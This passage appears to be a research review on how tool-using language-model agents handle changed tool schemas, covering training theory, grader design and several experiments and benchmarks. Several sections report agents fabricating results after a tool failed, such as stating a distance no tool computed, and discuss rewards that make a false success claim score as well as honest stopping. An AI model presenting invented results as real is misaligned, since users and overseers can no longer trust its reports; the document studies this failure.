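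On the real robot, a policy with memory, trained on variation, succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials. A policy trained on the same variation but without memory succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials, and a policy with neither failed all 10. These results suggest that variation accounted for most of the gain and that memory helped further, but the trials are few and the comparison lacks a policy with memory but no variation.

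OpenAI's robot hand gives more direct evidence that such policies infer hidden variables. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) started with a single simulated environment and had a program widen the range of variation as the policy improved. On the real hand, with sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6.

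They then studied the policy in simulation. The first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips took about 4 seconds each. When they changed the physics partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again. They also used a separate network to predict the physical parameters from the policy's internal memory. At the start of an episode its predictions were no better than guesses, but after some seconds of handling it was right more than 80 percent of the time about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, even though nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size. In a related task with a plain block, this accuracy was 68 percent for the policy with the least varied training and 83 percent for the one with the most.

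The refund example shows why variation has this effect. If dollars and cents are equally likely in training and the description doesn't reveal which applies, a policy that always sends 25 earns an average reward of 0.5, while one that first checks the unit earns 1 − c. Checking is therefore better whenever c is below 0.5, whereas in the frozen environment it was worse for any positive c. A language model has the memory to do this because its earlier calls and their results stay in its context.

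Chen, Hu and colleagues bound the gap in reward between the ideal policy from such training and a policy that knew the real environment from the start. For M possible environments and a task of H steps, the gap grows at most with the square root of M³H, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how quickly the agent can move between states. The loss per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer, because the agent spends most of a long task knowing, or nearly knowing, which environment it is in. They also show that a policy without memory cannot achieve this in the worst case.

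If, for every pair of environments, at least one action draws clearly different responses, the gap hardly grows with H. But halving the difference between those responses multiplies the bound on the gap by about 16. These are worst-case limits, not forecasts. They suggest that an agent should adapt easily to a version that returns a distinctive error and struggle with one whose responses look almost unchanged.

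### Changes that leave no evidence

If two versions return identical responses to everything an agent does, the agent's history has the same probabilities under both. Its policy depends only on that history, so the agent behaves the same way under both versions, however it was trained. Each response is equally likely under either version, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the agent's estimate of p unchanged.

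A shop that answers "refund succeeded" for both 25 dollars and 25 cents puts the agent in this position. To tell the versions apart, the agent has to take an action whose result differs between them. There are three main candidates:

- A read-back, in which the agent looks up the refund it has just made. This works if the record says "$0.25", but not if it repeats "amount: 25" without a unit. It also comes after the payment, so it can only limit the damage.
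- A version query. This needs a service that reports its version, and an agent or host that knows what changed between versions.
- A small trial. The agent refunds 1 unit, looks at the customer's balance and then sends the rest, which is 24 if the unit is dollars and 2,499 if it is cents. The customer gets exactly $25 in both cases, provided the shop allows partial refunds.

Varying the version in training can teach an agent to use these actions, but only if the simulated shop offers them. If the agent has no balance to look up, the best it can learn is to guess the more common version.

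The agent also needs its evidence before it pays, because some mistakes cannot be undone. The results of Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. To show what happens when this assumption fails, they describe an agent that must choose one of M doors and cannot come back. Only one door leads to any reward, and nothing in the first room reveals which, so with probability 1 − 1/M the agent picks wrongly and loses the whole episode's reward. An agent that underpays a refund can send the remaining $24.75, but it may not be able to recover an overpayment of $2,475.

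### Too much variation, and too little

Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch at four fixed levels of variation and found that more variation slowed learning. Learning was much faster when they widened the range gradually. They suspect that a hard enough task with enough variation would be impossible to learn from scratch, because the policy would hardly ever earn a reward.

Agents may also become overcautious. If half the training tasks contain a silent change of unit, then under the checking rule a check on a single refund is worth up to 0.5 × $24.75, or about $12.37. At a real service where p is 0.1 percent, the same check is worth about 2.5 cents. An agent that still checked as if half its tasks contained a change would delay customers and run up costs for almost no benefit. A builder can reduce this by making changes in training as rare as real ones, but then the agent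 sees few examples of them. The builder can also keep changes frequent and tie them to visible clues, such as the age of the tool description, so that the agent can learn when p is high. More variation does not always make agents more robust. In a training experiment by Lv and colleagues, raising the share of altered examples from 30 to 40 percent brought no further gain.

Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the real environment is one of those in the training set, so their guarantee does not apply if a provider makes a kind of change that nobody simulated. Robots have sometimes coped with such changes. When Peng and colleagues taped a packet of chips under the puck, the success rate stayed at about 90 percent. But when they left the delay between actions out of the variation, the success rate fell from 89 to 29 percent, even though they still varied many other features.

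Even a change that is in the training set can be too rare to affect which policy has the best average reward. Chen, Hu and colleagues construct a case with two actions, one safe and one usually worse. For a task of 100 steps there are 405 environments. In 404 of them, trying the second action reduces the reward by at least 0.25 compared with the safe one. In the last, the second action adds 0.5 at every step, or 50 over the task. The expected gain from trying it is at most 50 / 405, or about 0.12, which is less than the expected loss, so the policy with the best average never tries it and misses the extra 50 in the last environment.

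The checking rule applies here again, with p equal to 1 in 405. If a builder's simulated changes nearly all rename fields and only a rare one switches units, an agent can earn the highest average reward without learning to check units.

### Graders under drift

All these derivations assume that reward measures success in the running version. Whether it does depends on the grader. One common kind of grader compares the agent's call with an expected call. ToolRL, a training recipe that Zhou and colleagues build on, does this by rewarding the correct tool name and parameters. The other kind checks the final state, for example whether the customer has received $25. The table shows what each kind rewards if the simulated service changes and the builder does not update the grader.

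| Change | Grader that expects the old call | Grader that checks the money paid |
|---|---|---|
| `amount` becomes `refund_amount` | Rewards the old call, which fails, and penalises the corrected one | Rewards only the corrected call |
| `amount` is now in cents | Rewards a refund of 25 cents and penalises one of $25 | Rewards only the $25 refund |
| The endpoint is retired without a replacement | Rewards a call that cannot succeed | Rewards nothing, including a correct decision to stop |

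With the first kind of grader, varying the schema would be worse than freezing it, because the agent would earn reward for ignoring the change. Even if the builder rewrites the expected call for every version, the grader may penalise a read-back or a version query because it is not among the expected calls. That penalty raises c and trains the agent not to check, even though p is no longer zero.

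A final-state grader leaves the agent free to check, but it can also misgrade. If it requires a single refund record of $25, it will reject an agent that sent $1 as a trial and then $24. If it only requires that such a record exist, it will accept an agent that paid the customer twice. It should add up everything the customer received and confirm that nothing else changed.

Endpoint retirement needs a separate rule. If only completing the task earns reward, every action earns zero once the endpoint is gone, so stopping honestly scores no better than falsely claiming that the refund went through. If the grader reads only the agent's final message, the false claim may score higher. Lv and colleagues found that their RL-trained agents made up answers after fatal errors, and they attribute this to rewards designed as if every task could be solved.

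Suppose instead that the grader gives a reward s for stopping when the task really is impossible, and 1 for completing a possible one. Let u be the agent's estimate of the probability that no route remains. Stopping earns us on average. Carrying on earns at most 1 − u. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

u > 1 / (1 + s).

With s = 0, the threshold is 1, so stopping is never better than another attempt. With s = 0.25, the agent should stop once it is 80 percent sure the task is impossible, and with s = 1, once it is 50 percent sure. The grader has to identify which tasks are impossible, because an agent that earned s for stopping on any task could collect it without trying. The training set also needs both possible and impossible tasks. If every error message in training meant the endpoint had been retired, an agent would learn to give up at the first error, even when correcting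 a field name would have fixed it.

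## Experiments that train agents on one schema and test them on another

Only a test on a changed schema can show whether an agent trained on fixed tools reads the schema or recalls it from training. In 2026, two research teams each trained a model on one version of a set of tools, changed the tools and measured how the agent behaved. Most of the changes were announced, so an agent that read its prompt carefully could have handled nearly all of them.

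### Household tasks with renamed and merged tools

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. They turned its commands into 13 tools and wrote three versions of the schema. Version 1.1 renames the tools and their parameters. Version 2.0 also merges the 13 tools into five, most of which have an `action` parameter for choosing the operation. To walk to a drawer, the agent has to write one of these:

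```
v1.0   Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
v1.1   NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
v2.0   ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The chores are the same in all three versions. A call in the wrong form returns "Invalid tool format", so the change is easy to detect, but the error contains no information about the right form.

The team trained two open models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on version 1.0 only. They used 3,553 tasks for training and 274 others for testing. A completed task earned a reward of 10, and each invalid action subtracted 0.1. They compared two RL methods. GRPO has the model attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, giving every step of an attempt the same credit. GiGPO also compares individual steps that started from the same situation, so it can credit a good step in a failed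 attempt.

They also varied how much information the harness (the software around the model, earlier called the host) gave the agent. In the sparse setting, each tool had a one-line description. In the rich setting, the description explained when the tool works and what it is for, and at every step the agent also saw what it was carrying and which tools it could use. An intermediate setting added only the list of usable tools to the sparse setting.

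The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the 7B model completed, averaged over three runs.

| Training on v1.0 | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1, renamed | v2.0, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

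The untrained model did better with the merged tools than with the original ones, so the merged tools are not harder in themselves. With the sparse harness, GRPO training raised success on the original tools from 7.4 to 55.6 percent but lowered it on the merged tools from 13.5 to 2.7 percent. This is the only setting in which either model clearly scored lower than before training. The 3B model trained the same way fell back to about its starting level, at 5.2 percent against 5.4.

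Renaming did much less damage to the 7B model on average. With GiGPO and the sparse harness, nearly all of the six-point loss came from tasks in which the agent examines an object under a lamp. Success on those tasks fell from 75.3 to 21.5 percent, while success on other types barely changed. After GRPO training with the sparse harness, renaming alone cut the smaller model's success from 56.0 to 19.7 percent.

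### What the failed calls looked like

On the merged tools, 81.2 percent of the calls from the GiGPO-trained 7B model with the sparse harness were invalid. In the examples Kim and colleagues print, the model made up new variants of the old tool name, `Go`, including `GoTo`, `GoToLocation` and `GoToDiningTable`. With the intermediate harness, 75.1 percent of calls were invalid, including `navigate_to("countertop 1")`. That model had evidently picked up `navigate_to` from the new schema, where it is a value, but used it as a tool name. In these examples, the models still wrote a separate tool for each verb, as they had in training.

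With the rich harness, 95.7 percent of the calls were correctly formatted. Success still fell from 86.9 to 69.6 percent, because 34.9 percent of the correctly formatted calls were for actions that were impossible at the time, such as taking an object from a closed drawer.

Coding agents show a similar effect when their harness, the software around them, changes. *CoTrace* (2026) tested a base model and its SFT and RL versions on repairing real software bugs. In an unfamiliar harness, the SFT version fixed 24.7 percent of the bugs, compared with 34.7 percent for the base model. Much of this apparent loss of skill came from trouble with the interface. In the harness developed alongside the SFT version, the same model fixed 35.0 percent, and runs that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64.

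### How much the hints explain

The rich harness is the most encouraging part of the household study, but the operator of a live service couldn't copy all of it. Kim and colleagues computed the list of currently usable tools from the simulator, which tracks the state of every drawer and lamp. A payments company's API provides no advance list of which calls will succeed. The other two additions are more realistic, since a harness can record what the agent is carrying and a developer can write fuller descriptions. The rich harness combines all three, so its results don't show how much the other two would achieve without the list.

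More information did not always help. On the merged tools, the GRPO-trained 7B model scored 63.6 percent with the intermediate harness and 53.0 percent with the rich one. The GiGPO-trained model did better with the rich harness, scoring 69.6 percent compared with 37.8 percent with the intermediate one.

The information also had to be there during training. The 7B model trained with GRPO on the sparse harness and tested on the rich one completed 55.4 percent of tasks on the original tools, no better than without the extra information. When trained with the rich harness from the start, it completed 77.9 percent. This comparison used only version 1.0, but it suggests that better documentation may do little for an agent trained without it.

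A smaller experiment on WebShop, a simulated online store, avoids the problem of hints from the simulator, because the store's pages list the available actions anyway. The 3B model learned to shop with two tools, `Search` and `Click`. In the changed version, five specialised tools replaced `Click`, including one for choosing product options. The richer harness differed only in adding a line that showed which options the agent had already selected. After training with GiGPO, the model's success rate fell from 54.7 to 33.5 percent after the tool change without that line, and from 65.3 to 61.9 percent with it. Without the line, the average attempt also grew from 5.0 to 10.6 turns, out of a maximum of 15.

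This line made a surprisingly large difference, given that it contains nothing about the new tools. Perhaps an agent without it has to work out what it has selected from its own earlier calls, and after the change those calls no longer look like the ones it trained on. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. With GRPO, the advantage on the changed tools was smaller, at 48.7 percent against 43.4 percent.

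### One model trained by imitation and by reward

Lv and colleagues compared SFT with RL and tested a wider range of changes. They built a simulated map service with twelve tools, using data on places in Beijing. One tool turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number back into a name. Others calculate distances or look up ticket prices. They replaced the real names and numbers with random ones so that a model could not answer from memory.

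They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks, using SFT for 800 steps or GRPO for 280. Performance on the unchanged tools had levelled off by then for both versions, which they tested on 880 tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, taken from the paper's appendices. Where the team altered one tool at a time, the figure is the average across those tools.

| What changed | Untrained | SFT | RL |
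|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A tool has a new name with the same meaning | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| A tool has a random code for a name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A familiar name now belongs to a tool with another purpose | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| A price tool applies a different discount | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| An error message gives a new parameter value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
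| An error message names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| A tool returns an error without advice | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| A tool returns an empty result | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| The tools' inputs and outputs are reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

These scores understate the failures because many of the 880 tasks never use the altered tool. For example, a model that failed every adult-ticket question could still answer every question about phone numbers.

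A new name with the same meaning did little harm, as in the household study. Replacing names with random codes hurt the SFT model much more, although the descriptions still explained what each tool did. *Hammer* (2024) reports an early example of this weakness in a 1-billion-parameter model built for tool calls. The model performed significantly worse when the team replaced function and parameter names with random strings, even though the descriptions held all the information it needed.

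The hardest naming test gave a familiar tool a new purpose and moved its old job to a tool with an unfamiliar name. For example, the distance tool now returned a fixed test value for Beijing and Shanghai. In one failed run, the model read the new description and mentioned the change in its reasoning, but still called the tool and gave the test value, 300, as its answer.

The discount test changed what a returned number meant. In training, the adult-ticket tool returned half the original price, and in the test it returned a tenth. The description stated the new rule, but the change would not cause an error, much like a refund field that switches from dollars to cents. The RL model's score did not drop. The SFT model's score dropped to 68.9 percent when the adult discount changed and to 76.5 percent when the child discount changed. In one of the SFT model's failures, the tool returned 18.8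 and the model wrote the correct calculation, 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the result as 94, followed by the correct answer, 188, in brackets. 94 is the result of dividing 18.8 by 0.2, the child discount from training.

### Why SFT continues its old plan

The methods differ most clearly in the three rows about failed calls. In each test, another tool on the list could do the same job. The RL model scored 62.5 percent after an empty result, 67.7 percent after a plain error and 89.1 percent when the error named the replacement, so it made good use of the advice. The SFT model scored between 55 and 58 percent in all three, so its success hardly depended on what the service returned.

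In one SFT run, the model requested a distance with the parameter `mode` set to 2, and the service replied that `mode` now had to be 3. The model treated the 3 as information about which of the two places was the main one, then looked up a phone number. In another run, the model called a tool by its old name, received an error, made up the missing coordinates and calculated a distance from them.

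Lv and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which all came from successful runs. Because every result in them confirmed the plan, the model could predict the next call well without checking whether the last one had worked. An RL agent makes its own mistakes during training, sees the errors and receives less reward if it ignores them. The comparison therefore varies both the training method and whether the model had ever seen an error. The team's remedy, which adds failed calls to the SFT examples, suggests that seeing errors matters a great deal.

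SFT also removed most of the model's existing ability to change course after an error. The team scored how promptly an agent did this, with 1 meaning immediately. When the error message named a replacement tool, the untrained model averaged 0.90, the SFT model 0.21 and the RL model 0.99. When the message gave a new parameter value, SFT lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.01.

The SFT model was equally reluctant to use a new tool when the old ones still worked. In a further test, the team added a tool that did the work of two existing ones in a single call. It accounted for 6 to 28 percent of the untrained model's calls, depending on the tool, 4 to 15 percent of the RL model's, and only about 1 percent of the SFT model's. Accuracy hardly suffered because the models could still call the two older tools, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would not detect this reluctance.

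### Where both methods fail

Both methods did badly when the team reversed the tools' inputs and outputs. In training, the agent could get coordinates from a name, but in the test it had to get a phone number from the name first and use that to get the coordinates. The prompt described the new order, but both models often behaved as if the old connections still existed. The RL model, which lost almost nothing when a tool had a new name, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 percent. It seems to have learned to read individual tool descriptions while memorising the order in which to use the tools.

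They also failed when a necessary tool stopped working and nothing could replace it. The untrained model correctly answered that the task was impossible in 12.2 percent of cases, and the SFT model did so in no more than 0.3 percent at any checkpoint. In one run, the SFT model received an error from the distance tool and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had calculated it.

The RL model usually noticed the failure. It sometimes declined to answer, but often made up an answer. In one run, it wrote that the tool was unavailable, proposed assuming "approximately 10000 meters" and submitted that as its answer. In training, Lv and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the proper format, so a refusal could score no higher than a wrong guess.

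To check whether the simulator had caused these results, the team replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese map provider. They rebuilt the training and test data from its real responses and retrained both models. The RL model again handled new names and advice in error messages better than the SFT model, both models did worse with empty results, and the SFT model almost never refused. This makes it unlikely that artificial return values caused the original results. But only one of the twelve tools was real, and because the researchers still made the changes themselves, the test does not show how often an agent would encounter such changes in practice.

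### Whether the frozen schema is the cause

Most of the agents in these studies learned something general as well as something tied to the training schema. In the household study, the agent trained using GiGPO with the sparse harness scored 81.0 percent on the original tools and 33.2 percent on the merged ones, where the untrained model scored 13.5 percent. The share of the improvement that carried over is a fairer measure than the fall in score. Training added 73.6 points on the original tools and 19.7 on the merged ones, so about 27 percent of the gain carried over. With the rich harness, 58 percent did. In the map study, when a familiar name had a new purpose, the share was 55 percent for SFT and 77 percent for RL.

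Lv and colleagues conclude that longer training on fixed tools makes the problem worse, as might be expected if fixed tools cause it, but the results in their appendices are less clear. On the test with familiar names and new purposes, the SFT model improved from 34.7 percent at step 200 to 49.8 percent at step 800, and the RL model improved from 48.2 percent at step 40 to 68.7 percent at step 280. The RL model's score on the unchanged tools rose faster, so the share of that score it retained on the changed tools fell from 89 to 75 percent. Whether robustness declined therefore depends on whether it is measured by the score on the changed tools or by the share retained.

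Their related finding, that agents explore less after an empty result as training goes on, has similar problems. Between steps 40 and 280, the RL model's use of the backup tool rose for two of the three tools and fell for the third. The one clear decline was in the RL model's accuracy when the distance tool's `mode` value changed. It dropped from 78.5 percent at step 160 to 68.5 percent at step 280.

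Testing at a different point in training can reverse the conclusion. With reversed tools, the SFT model scored 13.4 percent at step 400, below the untrained model's 20.2, but 39.7 at step 800. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes the same pattern in models trained on long worked solutions, whose performance on other tasks fell at first and then rose above its starting level. Someone who tested only an early checkpoint would conclude that SFT had lowered performance, though more training might reverse the loss.

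Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the proposed mechanism more directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used SFT to teach models Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the instructions replaced these with other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4. As training continued, the success rate and the share of responses that used the permitted symbols both rose briefly, then fell to near zero.

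The team then built a fake version of the game, which showed the new instructions but still accepted only the old commands. The models did almost as well there as in the original game. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the part of the prompt that never changed in training. When the team varied the command names during training, the models followed new instructions and failed in the fake game. This suggests that training with an unchanging prompt caused the problem, at least for SFT on a small game. The result may not carry over to tool calls, which have longer descriptions and many more possible arguments.

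Studies of RL have produced conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) found that agents trained with RL overfit to the wording of their prompts. But in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found no such harm from RL when they trained Qwen3-4B on one schema and tested it on eleven rewritten ones that allowed the same actions. SFT lowered success on several of the rewritten schemas, with the largest drop, from 66 to 40 percent, on one that grouped related functions into larger tools. RL did not lower success on any of them, and raised it from 36 to 47 percent on the one that merged each domain's functions into a single tool. In the household study, GRPO had reduced success on merged tools to almost zero.

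The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-4B already solved 77 percent of tasks on the original schema, and RL added only five points. The 7B model in the household study started at 7.4 percent, so it had to learn the chores and the call format together. But starting points can't explain everything, because GiGPO started from the same point and did far less damage.

Some of the errors also appear without any training on the old schema. When Liu, Tan and colleagues gave merged tools to Qwen3 and the smaller Qwen2.5 models without training them further, the models kept calling the individual functions by name. This resembles `navigate_to("countertop 1")` in the household study. The tendency to call a separate tool for each verb may therefore come partly from the models' earlier training, and the frozen environment may strengthen it. The newer Qwen3.5 models made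 almost none of these errors.

Nearly all of these experiments used models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading agents. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer suggestive evidence about a larger model. They gave three new image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter research agent trained on a fixed set of search and browsing tools. On 100 visual questions, the new tools made up about 8 percent of its tool calls, compared with 38 percent for a general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size and 26 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent made about as many image-description calls as Gemini, but more than three times as many web searches. The models differ in many ways besides the tools they trained on, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

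The training tasks were also narrow, with only 12 or 13 tools. The theory predicts smaller losses for agents that train on thousands of tools, but neither main study varied the number. Neither study trained an RL agent on several versions of the same tools, so it is hard to separate the effect of a frozen schema from the effects of RL on a small model. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* comes closer to such a test, because it compares a model trained on static tools with one that encountered changing tools during training.

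## Benchmarks that change the tools given to finished models

Training a model several times is expensive, which is one reason most of the experiments above used small models. Testing a finished model costs far less, so several teams have taken large commercial models as they are and changed their tools. These benchmarks can show how well a strong model works with a toolset after a change, but not whether a frozen training environment caused a failure, because outsiders don't know which tools the model saw in training. In most of them, the model reads an up-to-date description before it acts, so the changes are announced.

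### Rewriting the code of real servers

Liu and colleagues recorded how MCP servers changed over time and built MCPEvol-Bench to apply the same kinds of change to working servers. Old releases often no longer ran, so the team had a language model write new ones.

The team began with 123 servers that need no private access key and offer 1,272 tools in total. The model DeepSeek-Chat wrote tasks that each require several servers. The team kept tasks that scored at least 9 out of 10 for solvability and 6 for usefulness, then had agents attempt them and checked the runs. This left 201 tasks. On average, the agent sees about 26 tools per task and needs 4.4 calls.

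The changes come from 11 "mutation operators", each an instruction for one kind of edit.

| Level | Operators |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace a tool with a new version; remove a tool and move its job to another; add a tool and rewrite related descriptions |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters; change a type, a constraint or whether a field is required; remove low-value parameters; change the parameters and the tool's description together |
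| Description | Rewrite the tool's description, the parameters' descriptions, or both |

One round of change works as follows:

1. A program finds the source code that registers and implements each tool.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 picks an operator and rewrites that code, keeping the original functions and backward compatibility.
3. If the new code passes a syntax check, the team starts the server, and DeepSeek-Chat writes test cases for the altered tools.

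Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on the original servers, again after three rounds, and again after five. DeepSeek-Chat read the record of each run and rated how fully the agent had completed the task on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
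| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
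| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

### What the decline measures

The percentages are relative to each model's original score, so GPT-5.4's 13.7 percent drop is a loss of 0.99 points on a ten-point scale, not a 13.7 percent increase in failed tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.38 points. Judging by the spread of the five repeated evaluations, that is less than twice the standard error, so the evidence of a loss for this model is weak.

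Part of the decline may come from the tasks, because the team checked whether they were solvable on the original servers only. The later test cases cover each altered tool by itself, but even if every tool works, the set may be a poor fit for a task. Opus's score of 6.77 after five rounds suggests that most tasks remained solvable, though they could have become longer or more ambiguous.

A further test used 50 real earlier releases that still ran, covering 86 tasks. Scores were lower than on the current releases by 12.3 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1 percent for Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that real changes do the same harm as simulated ones. But these releases are older than the tasks and may lack something that a task needs. If scores fall by similar amounts whether the releases are newer or older than the tasks, a likely reason is that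 the tasks suit the servers DeepSeek-Chat wrote them for.

Every run also started with the current descriptions and no memory of the earlier servers, so the agents had no outdated beliefs about these public packages except any they might have kept from training. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a model handles a differently designed toolset.

The kinds of error fit this reading. Liu and colleagues classified the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Planning errors, such as skipping a precondition or stopping too early, rose by about 35 percent, as did reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's output. (The introduction gives 34.1 percent for planning and 35.6 for reasoning, but the results section reverses them.) Neither calls with invalid names or parameters nor choices of unsuitable tools rose significantly. The models could evidently read the new schemas well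 enough to write valid calls, but they used the tools less well.

In one task, the agent must find next Wednesday's morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a list in a file. On the original server, the agent searched for all trains between the two cities and got full marks. The search tool's rewritten description still allows either a name or a station code, but adds that another tool can look up the code. Given this description, the agent looked up codes and searched only between one station in each city, and its score fell to 5. The old call was still valid, so an agent that overlooked the new wording would probably have done better.

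Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with extra components on the late-stage servers. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.71 with a memory component and to 6.60 with one that has the model reflect on its mistakes. They conclude that such components help agents adapt. But they tested them only on the late-stage servers, so the components may improve the agent's performance in general rather than its ability to adapt.

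### Keeping tasks solvable while the tools change

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system for changing an environment without breaking its tasks. ProEvolve represents the environment as a graph whose nodes are pieces of data, such as a user ID or an order ID. An arrow from one node to another can stand for a tool, such as one that takes a user ID and returns that user's orders. A language model edits the graph, and ProEvolve then generates the schemas, data models, tool code and tests from the edited version.

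Suppose a shop starts offering payment in instalments. The edit adds a node for the instalment plan, connects it to the existing data, and adds an arrow for a new tool, `get_installment_schedule`. A builder making these changes by hand could easily add the tool and forget the data behind it.

ProEvolve creates the tasks from the same graph. It picks a connected part of the graph and fills the database with the customers and orders that part requires. It then works through the task by following the graph's arrows and records the facts that a successful agent must obtain. The grader accepts any route to those facts, so it doesn't mark a correct answer wrong because a tool was renamed.

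Li and colleagues started with a shop that had 51 tools and produced 50 sequences of three changes to it. In each sequence, the first change adds a capability, the second adds shortcuts that replace several calls with one, and the third deprecates part of the environment by removing or disabling it. The table gives the percentage of task steps that each model completed.

| Model | Original shop | New capability | Shortcuts | Deprecation |
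|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

The paper compares each version with the original shop, and every model except Gemini did worse after deprecation than it did there. Because the changes accumulate, the version just before deprecation is a better comparison. All five models scored lower after deprecation than on that version, by between 3 and 32 points.

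GPT-5 also made 20.6 tool calls per task after deprecation, up from 14.9 in the previous version and 8.1 in the original. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts to use deprecated tools. A model new to the shop would have little reason to call a tool missing from its list, so some of these tools were probably still listed but returned errors. If so, this part of the benchmark partly tests how models handle unannounced changes.

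ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, which helps keep the tasks solvable. But a difference in scores between versions then reflects both the new tools and the new tasks, so Li and colleagues' description of their comparisons as "counterfactual" is too strong.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks the same across six versions of a large toolset and replays a working solution in each. A change may rename a tool or its parameters, split one tool into several, or merge several into one. The old tool either stays beside the new ones or disappears. The team rejects any change that would make an original function unavailable. They also shorten some descriptions or leave them out of date, which therefore do not fully document the changes.

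Liu, Tan and colleagues, whose training experiment used rewritten schemas, have a simpler method for existing benchmarks. A proxy shows the model a rewritten schema and converts each valid call back to the original schema, so the task and the underlying service stay the same. The proxy drops invalid calls without an error message or a retry, so the test is harsher than most real services, which would at least return an error.

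GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex has the best result on Δτ-Bench, completing 42.3 percent of tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.7 percent, GPT-5.5 without Codex 31.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 30.0 percent and Kimi K3 28.3 percent. The agent has to find its tools in a catalogue that spans 42 domains and contains many overlapping tools. This would be hard even if the catalogue never changed, so the scores don't measure how much performance is lost to change.

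A separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 comes closer to isolating the effect of versions. The model did better when given only the relevant, currently valid tools than when the list also contained tools from other versions. Also giving it the best sequence of calls brought no further gain. In this benchmark, finding the right current tools and using them correctly seems harder than planning, whereas planning errors grew considerably in MCPEvol-Bench.

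### When the catalogue only grows

In MCPEvol-Bench, adding a tool lowered scores more than any other operator did, even though a new tool breaks no existing call. It lowered them by 0.96 points, followed by adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions (0.90) and rewriting a tool's description (0.81). Removing a tool lowered scores by 0.13 points, while replacing a tool and removing parameters each raised them slightly.

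These numbers are best read as a ranking, because several edits can affect the same task and Liu and colleagues divided the change in score equally among them. The −0.96 for added tools is almost as large as GPT-5.4's whole loss over five rounds, so it can't be the typical effect of one edit. Removal appears to do little harm partly because the operator moves the removed tool's job to another tool. ProEvolve's deprecation, which can remove a route to the data altogether, did far more damage. Still, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that adding a similar tool did most of the harm in their experiments, while edits to existing schemas did very little.

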